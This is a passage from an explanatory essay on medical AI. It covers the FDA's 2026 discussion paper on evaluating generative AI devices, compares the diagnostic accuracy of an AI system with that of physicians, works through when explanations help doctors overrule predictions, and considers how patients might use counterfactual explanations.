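The agency is considering a different approach for devices built on generative AI, such as language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on assessing them in a similar way to doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A company cannot test a language model on every question people will ask it, just as a medical school cannot test a student on every patient she will meet.

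*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, describes three stages of evaluation. A device would first take standardised tests in up to ten areas. One directly tests for brittleness by checking whether the device answers consistently when someone rewords or repeats a question. Others cover whether it recognises emergencies, signals uncertainty and works equally well for different groups of patients. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, from old patient records to trained actors or a clinical trial, depending on the risk. The developer would keep checking the device after release, and the FDA asks whether close monitoring could make up for weaker evidence beforehand.

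None of the ten areas covers explaining an individual answer, which fits the view of critics who put validation ahead of explanation. Testing these areas would catch some faults that a doctor reading one answer at a time would miss, but it might not catch another rule like the asthma one unless someone thought to write a test for it.

The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal policy may be months or years away. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI during its 2027 fiscal year.

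### Whether very accurate models still need explaining

The AI systems in most of these trials were only somewhat better than the doctors, but newer ones are much better on some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study in which a diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard published cases, the system's diagnosis was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

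With a gap like this, a doctor who overrules the AI is usually making things worse. Suppose she sees 100 of the hard cases. The AI is right in 83 and wrong in 17. Its explanations help her spot half of the wrong ones, and she then finds the right diagnosis 36% of the time, which saves

17 × 0.5 × 0.36 ≈ 3 patients.

If the same explanations lead her to reject more than 3 of the 83 correct diagnoses, they do more harm than good. In the first melanoma study, clinicians ended up disagreeing with the AI in 18% of the cases where it was right, and at that rate she would reject about 15 of the 83.

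High accuracy therefore weakens the case for using explanations to help doctors overrule individual predictions, but it weakens the case for using them to find faults in the model much less. A rule that endangered one patient in 50 would lower an 83% score by at most two points, too little for anyone to notice, and the asthma rule did not lower the score at all.

Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes models brittle. The facts in a published case are carefully chosen and accurate, while a real record may contain a wrong dose or a scan from an unfamiliar machine. The physicians in the study were also generalists, so a specialist with colleagues to ask would probably have done better than 36%.

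### What a patient could do with an explanation

In all these trials, clinicians received the explanations, so the results don't show how patients would use them. Patients are less able to judge whether an explanation makes medical sense. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper suggests that software may count as riskier if it advises patients directly, because patients cannot check its answers.

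Like loan applicants, patients can spot mistakes in their own data. A person with diabetes who learns that her insulin dose depends on her weight can point out that the hospital recorded her weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

A counterfactual explanation could sometimes reveal more. If a hospital told a man with pneumonia, "We would have admitted you if you did not have asthma", he would not need training in statistics to ask for a second opinion. He is unlikely to have a legal right to that explanation, even in Europe, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions rarely apply if a doctor makes the final decision. His best chance of getting it is a doctor who can find out what the model relied on and is willing to tell him.
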